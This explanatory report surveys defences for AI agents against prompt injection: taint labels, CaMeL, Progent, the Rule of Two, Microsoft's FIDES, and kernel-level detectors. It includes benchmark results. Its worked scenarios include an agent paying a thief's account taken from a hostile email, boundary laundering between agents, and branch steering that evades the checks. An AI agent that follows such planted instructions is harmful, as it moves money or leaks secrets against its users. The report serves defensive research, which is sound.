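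A company can limit the intrusion by keeping only suspicious material and deleting it after a fixed period. A short period protects more people but lets a patient attacker wait until the earlier pieces have been deleted. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could let users prove facts about themselves, such as having only one account, without revealing who they are.

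## Restricting where data may flow

A guardrail that judges content has to decide whether something looks harmful. *Information-flow control* avoids that question. The software records where each value came from and refuses certain uses of it, whatever anyone intended. The approach uses four terms:

- A *source* is a place where data enters the run, such as the user's message, an inbox or the supplier file.
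- A *sink* is an operation through which data can do harm, such as a payment or an outgoing email.
- A *label* is a note that the software attaches to a value to record its source or who may read it.
- *Taint* is a label for untrusted or secret data that passes to everything computed from that data.

With labels, the fraudulent supplier payment goes like this:

1. The user asks the finance agent to pay this month's invoices, and the software labels the request "user".
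2. The agent opens the supplier's email. The software labels the whole text "unverified email" without judging what it says.
3. The agent takes the new account number from the email, and the number inherits the label.
4. The agent calls the payment tool with that number and 4,800 euros. The tool accepts only accounts labelled "supplier file", so the software refuses the call.

A flawless email gets the same label as a clumsy one, so the thief gains nothing by improving the text. The label also lets the payment check use a fact about an earlier item, where the account number came from, without having to read the email or compare account numbers.

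The same rule applies when an honest supplier announces a change of bank by email. The software blocks payments to the new account until someone calls the supplier on a known number and updates the file. A person therefore has to check one fact each time a supplier changes banks, but doesn't have to approve every payment.

The rule works only if the numbers in the supplier file are correct. In the two-agent version of the fraud, one agent copies the thief's number into the file on Monday and another pays it on Friday. If the file stores the number without its original label, the second agent reads it with the label "supplier file", and the payment goes through. The company would need a second rule to stop agents from writing unverified numbers into the file.

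### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the data

Ordinary code makes labels easy to track, because each line shows which values it uses. A language model doesn't, because any word in its context can influence any word it writes. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, therefore leaves most of the data handling to ordinary code. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its three parts:

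- A *privileged* model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the task. It never reads what the tools return.
- A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and extracts or summarises what the program needs. It has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values each result depends on, and checks security policies before each tool call.

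For the finance agent, the program might open the supplier's email, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and pass that number to the payment tool. An instruction hidden in the email can't add another payment, because the program is already written by the time it opens the email. This protection, which prevents untrusted data from adding steps to the program, is called *control-flow integrity*.

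But the email can still put a false account number into a payment already in the plan. Only a policy on the payment tool, such as the supplier-file rule, would stop that.

#### Tests on newer models

Peters-Gill and colleagues write that, in its original evaluation on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. They then adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents, in which one agent receives the request and calls specialised agents as tools. They made 949 attack attempts for each model and setting.

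| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent separately | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for the two models that were easy to attack. The newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it, so the test can't show how much CaMeL would protect them against an attacker who adapts.

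The researchers also did not enable any policies about data, partly because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. The figures therefore measure only control-flow integrity, and the finance agent could still have paid the thief in this configuration.

CaMeL also made agents less useful. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before the output exists, so the researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results. *ToolFence* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, because it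 generates whole programs.

#### How labels get lost between agents

The few attacks that succeeded when each agent used CaMeL all worked the same way. One agent read hostile text, correctly treated it as data, and then included it in its instructions to a second agent. The second agent treats whatever calls it as its user, so its privileged model read the hostile text as a trusted request and wrote a program that carried out the attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*.

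They also prove that the problem is general. Suppose that agents can put tool results into the instructions they send each other, and that one agent can read an untrusted source. If it can call another agent, some request will make it read the source and then send instructions that depend on the result. If another agent calls it, the caller can get the text from one call and include it in the instructions for the next. In both cases untrusted text becomes part of an agent's instructions, even though each agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

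Their extended version splits each call between agents into an instruction channel and a data channel. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and values in the data channel keep their labels. This lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

### Progent: rules on tool names and arguments

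CaMeL requires a developer to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead sits between an existing agent and its tools. Each rule specifies a tool and conditions on its arguments, such as "allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice". Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Each task needs different permissions, so a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request alone. After a tool result, the model may propose new rules. The result may contain an attack, so a *solver*, a program that settles logical questions, compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow only calls that the old rules allowed, the software applies them automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

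On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with GPT-4o and approved every expansion automatically, which they intended as a worst case. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and having a person review the rules reduced it to 0%. Only 6% of AgentDojo updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do.

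These results don't transfer directly to the supplier payment, because Progent's rules restrict an argument's value, not its source. The user's request contains no account number, so the first rule for the payment tool would probably allow any account. If the agent then reads the thief's email and the model proposes allowing payments only to the account named there, the solver would accept the change without asking anyone, because it narrows the rules. Progent also supports fixed rules, and one that listed the accounts in the supplier file would stop the fraud, but someone at the company would have to write and update it.

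*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and people make mistakes when writing them.

### The Rule of Two

Tracking every value takes a lot of work. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a much coarser restriction that a developer can apply by looking at what the agent is able to do. Within one session, an agent without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

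- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. Meta derived the rule partly from what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

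The finance agent has all three properties, because it reads outside email, uses the company's accounts and moves money. In Meta's example, an email assistant could avoid the first by reading messages only from trustworthy senders, but this would not stop the thief in the payment example, who writes from the supplier's real mailbox. Removing the second would leave the agent unable to pay anyone. Meta restricts the third by allowing messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them, which for payments amounts to the supplier-file rule.

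The Rule of Two applies to the whole session, so an agent that has read one harmless newsletter faces the same restrictions as one that has copied an account number from a stranger. Meta also warns that following the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

### How far these designs have reached products

Among the companies whose products appear here, Microsoft has done the most to restrict where data may flow, though only with experimental features. In May 2026 it added information-flow control to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The feature is called FIDES, after the design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

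Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates this restriction with an agent that sorts problem reports for a software project. The agent opens a public report that contains a hidden instruction to publish a secret file. If the model follows the instruction and reads the file, the software labels the file "private" and treats the whole context as private from then on. The tool for posting public comments accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person. Reading the file and posting a comment are each permitted separately, but the software restricts posting publicly after the file has been read.

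Labels can also stop a leak when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya with early sales figures and another from Marco, who is not supposed to receive them yet. Each email's label lists the people who may read it. A reply based on both may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the reply could go out automatically.

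Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent. This support is off by default and covers only selected tools. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its service can supply labels, but only on request.

There is less evidence of adoption outside Microsoft. The security company Sophos reported in SC Media that no mainstream agent program had adopted CaMeL or its two-model pattern, and named Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI. The article cites a study from April 2026 but may predate Microsoft's May release. Together, these accounts suggest that most people using agents in late 2026 had no protection of this kind.

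Rules on tool calls are easier to adopt because companies can use policy software they may already have. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance in which AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describe blocking every tool call by default as the most critical design pattern for agents. They recommend two existing policy engines for this, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. The guidance doesn't show how many companies follow this advice.

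### What flow rules miss

#### Influence without a visible path

When a model paraphrases an email, the new text may share no words with the original, so software that finds tainted data by matching text would lose the label. Microsoft's toolkit keeps the label by assuming that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read, so one untrusted item taints the rest of the run. If the finance agent worked this way and its payment tool refused untrusted contexts, opening any outside email would block even payments to accounts on file. Labeling each argument separately avoids this, and Microsoft's proposed extension to the protocol that connects agents and tools allows it, but it requires software that can establish where each argument came from.

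CaMeL tracks individual values, but untrusted data can still influence which part of a program runs. Suppose the program pays one of two suppliers with similar names, depending on which one an email mentions. Both account numbers come from the supplier file and carry the right label, yet the email's author has chosen who gets paid. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering* and don't count it as a violation of control-flow integrity, because both payments were already in the program. Similarly, in Hu and Wang's experiments, a check that followed data paths did no better than chance once the attack left no visible path.

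#### Labels and rules that somebody has to write

In Microsoft's toolkit, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label an inbox has no protection from it. Labelling everything as untrusted by default would be safer but would interrupt more legitimate work, and Microsoft has asked developers which default they prefer. The toolkit's experimental gateway for connecting other tools needs a description of each tool's output, a function that passes on labels, and a policy, which would be a lot for a company with hundreds of tools to write and maintain.

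#### Permitted data and permitted tools

A dishonest supplier could bill the company 4,800 euros for goods it never delivered. The account is in the supplier file and the amount is below the limit, so the payment satisfies the rule. The spa booking for Mei Lin poses the same problem, though nobody is being dishonest. The request, the client record and the session page all come from trusted sources, and the agent is allowed to make bookings. To catch the danger, a check has to account for the harm hot water can do to a pregnant woman, which no label records.

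Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires, such as one that persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

### Why one run can't prove that a secret is safe

A secret can leak even if nobody sends it anywhere. For example, Pandey and colleagues' scheduling assistant could reveal that a busy slot was a confidential interview through the free time it offered.

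A strict definition of secrecy, called *noninterference*, rules this out. It requires that changing the secret never changes what an outsider can observe. In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider explain why this requirement can't be a rule about single runs. Suppose the assistant has two possible secrets and two possible offers:

| | Offers 2 pm | Offers 4 pm |
|---|---|---|
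| **Busy with an ordinary meeting** | Run a | Run b |
| **Busy with a confidential interview** | Run c | Run d |

An assistant that always offers 2 pm produces only runs a and c, and one that always offers 4 pm produces only runs b and d. Neither offer reveals anything. A rule that accepts both assistants must accept all four runs, so it also accepts an assistant that produces a and d, whose offer reveals the secret every time.

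Checking runs one at a time leaves a gap similar to the one left by checking items separately. A monitor that sees all of one run still can't determine whether a different secret would have produced a different answer. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of runs, so that it applies to all the runs a system could produce. If a system always responds to the same input in the same way, two runs that differ only in the secret are enough to prove a leak when their answers differ. A language model's answers can vary at random, so a tester may need many runs with each secret.

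Taint tracking avoids the problem by enforcing a stricter rule, such as "send nothing to outsiders after reading a private calendar entry". A monitor can enforce that rule within one run, but it would also stop the two assistants that reveal nothing. A better design for this task would give the model only the list of free times, so the reason for the busy slot can't affect the offer.

### Linking the agent's records with the operating system's

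Labels in the agent's software cover only data that passes through that software. A tampered tool can read a password file and send it out while returning a normal result to the agent. The operating system can record those actions, but it can't relate them to the user's request on its own.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured what each kind of record contributes. They collected 4,047 sessions of a Claude agent working in isolated containers, with attacks planted in tools, files, web pages and user requests. Each container ran one session and had its own recorder for operating-system events, so they could match every event to its session. They then trained or prompted ten detectors to judge finished sessions from the agent's records, the operating system's records, or both. The table gives average AUROCs for four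 of the 12 kinds of attack.

| Attack | Agent's records | Operating system's records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Planting text in retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's choice between options | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The secret copying hardly shows in the agent's records because neither the reading nor the writing appears in its transcript. Planted text, by contrast, changes what the agent reads and writes but causes no unusual system activity. Using both agent and system records gave the best average result for 11 of the 12 attacks.

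The advantage was less consistent for attack families absent from the training data. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both kinds of record, but the highest AUROC, 0.922, came from a small language model that received only the operating system's records. These AUROCs don't show how many attacks a detector would catch at a false positive rate a company could accept.

King and colleagues' detectors mostly use summaries of a whole session, such as the number of files opened. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes AScope, a system that tries to reconstruct the path of an attack. AScope matches agent messages with process, file and network events by time, joins them into a graph, and gives the most suspicious paths to a language model. The model checks these paths for sensitive data going to untrusted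 destinations, unauthorised gains in privilege, and departures from the user's request.

In ten scenarios that the researchers built themselves, AScope found 55 of the 72 agents, files and other entities involved in attacks, with two false alarms. It did less well at recovering whole attack paths, finding 13 of 23 with three false alarms. When the same model read the raw logs without the graph, its F1 for individual entities fell from 85.3% to 21.9%.

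AScope did worse than an existing check when it had no operating-system records. On AgentDojo, which supplies only the agent's records, AScope and a version of Meta's AlignmentCheck each caught 284 of 288 successful attacks. But AScope flagged 22.7% of the other runs, while AlignmentCheck flagged 9.8%. Many of those false alarms may have been attacks that the agent read and ignored, which operating-system records could have helped to identify. AScope took 52 to 197 seconds to analyse one scenario, depending on the model, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to approving a payment.
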